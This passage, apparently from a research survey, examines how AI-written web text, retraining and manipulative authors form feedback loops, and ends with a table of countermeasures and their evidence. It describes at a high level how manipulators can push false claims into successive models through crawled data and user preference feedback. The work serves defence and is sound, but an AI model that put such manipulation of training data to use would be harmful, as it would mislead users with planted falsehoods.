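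Removing all AI-written text would speed up convergence but leave human-written spam in place. It would also remove accurate pages whose authors used a model only for the wording. More frequent retraining would cause successive models to learn false claims, such as an exaggerated battery life, sooner. Keeping every old crawl protects rare information but delays the correction of old mistakes.

Asking users to choose the best answers can make a model more helpful, but it also gives manipulators another way to influence the model. This method works poorly for faults that users can't see when they choose, such as a battery that wears out after a year.

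In the table, "settle" refers to successive models for measures that act on training, and to competing authors for measures that act on incentives.

| Measure | What it changes | Helps the loop settle | Improves the outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent text | Stable share of the data | Yes | Yes, if honest | Theory, small models |
| Filtering by origin | Model-written share λ | Speeds it up | Only against some manipulators | Theory, small tests |
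| Regularization | Effective strength of feedback | Yes | No guarantee | Theory |
| Retraining faster than authors edit | Who moves first | Not by itself | In some models | Theory, simulations |
| Less weight on easily faked features | Gain from faking | No | Yes, with commitment | Theory |
| Higher cutoff | Score needed for a citation | No | Yes, but burdens honest authors | Theory, credit data |
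| Random choice | Gain from a small edit | Only with commitment | Yes, with commitment | Theory |
| More even attribution | Reward for the closest page | Often | Often less relevant | Theory, simulations |
| Platform's own pages | Minimum needed to win a question | Under some conditions | Better coverage | Theory |
| Payment for sharing | Supply of original work | Indirectly | If payment follows quality | Theory, simulations |
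| Warning in the prompt | Reward for overt manipulation | Untested | Probably, for overt manipulation | Tests on five models |
| Spam penalties | Expected cost of manipulation | Untested | Unclear | Reports from live search |
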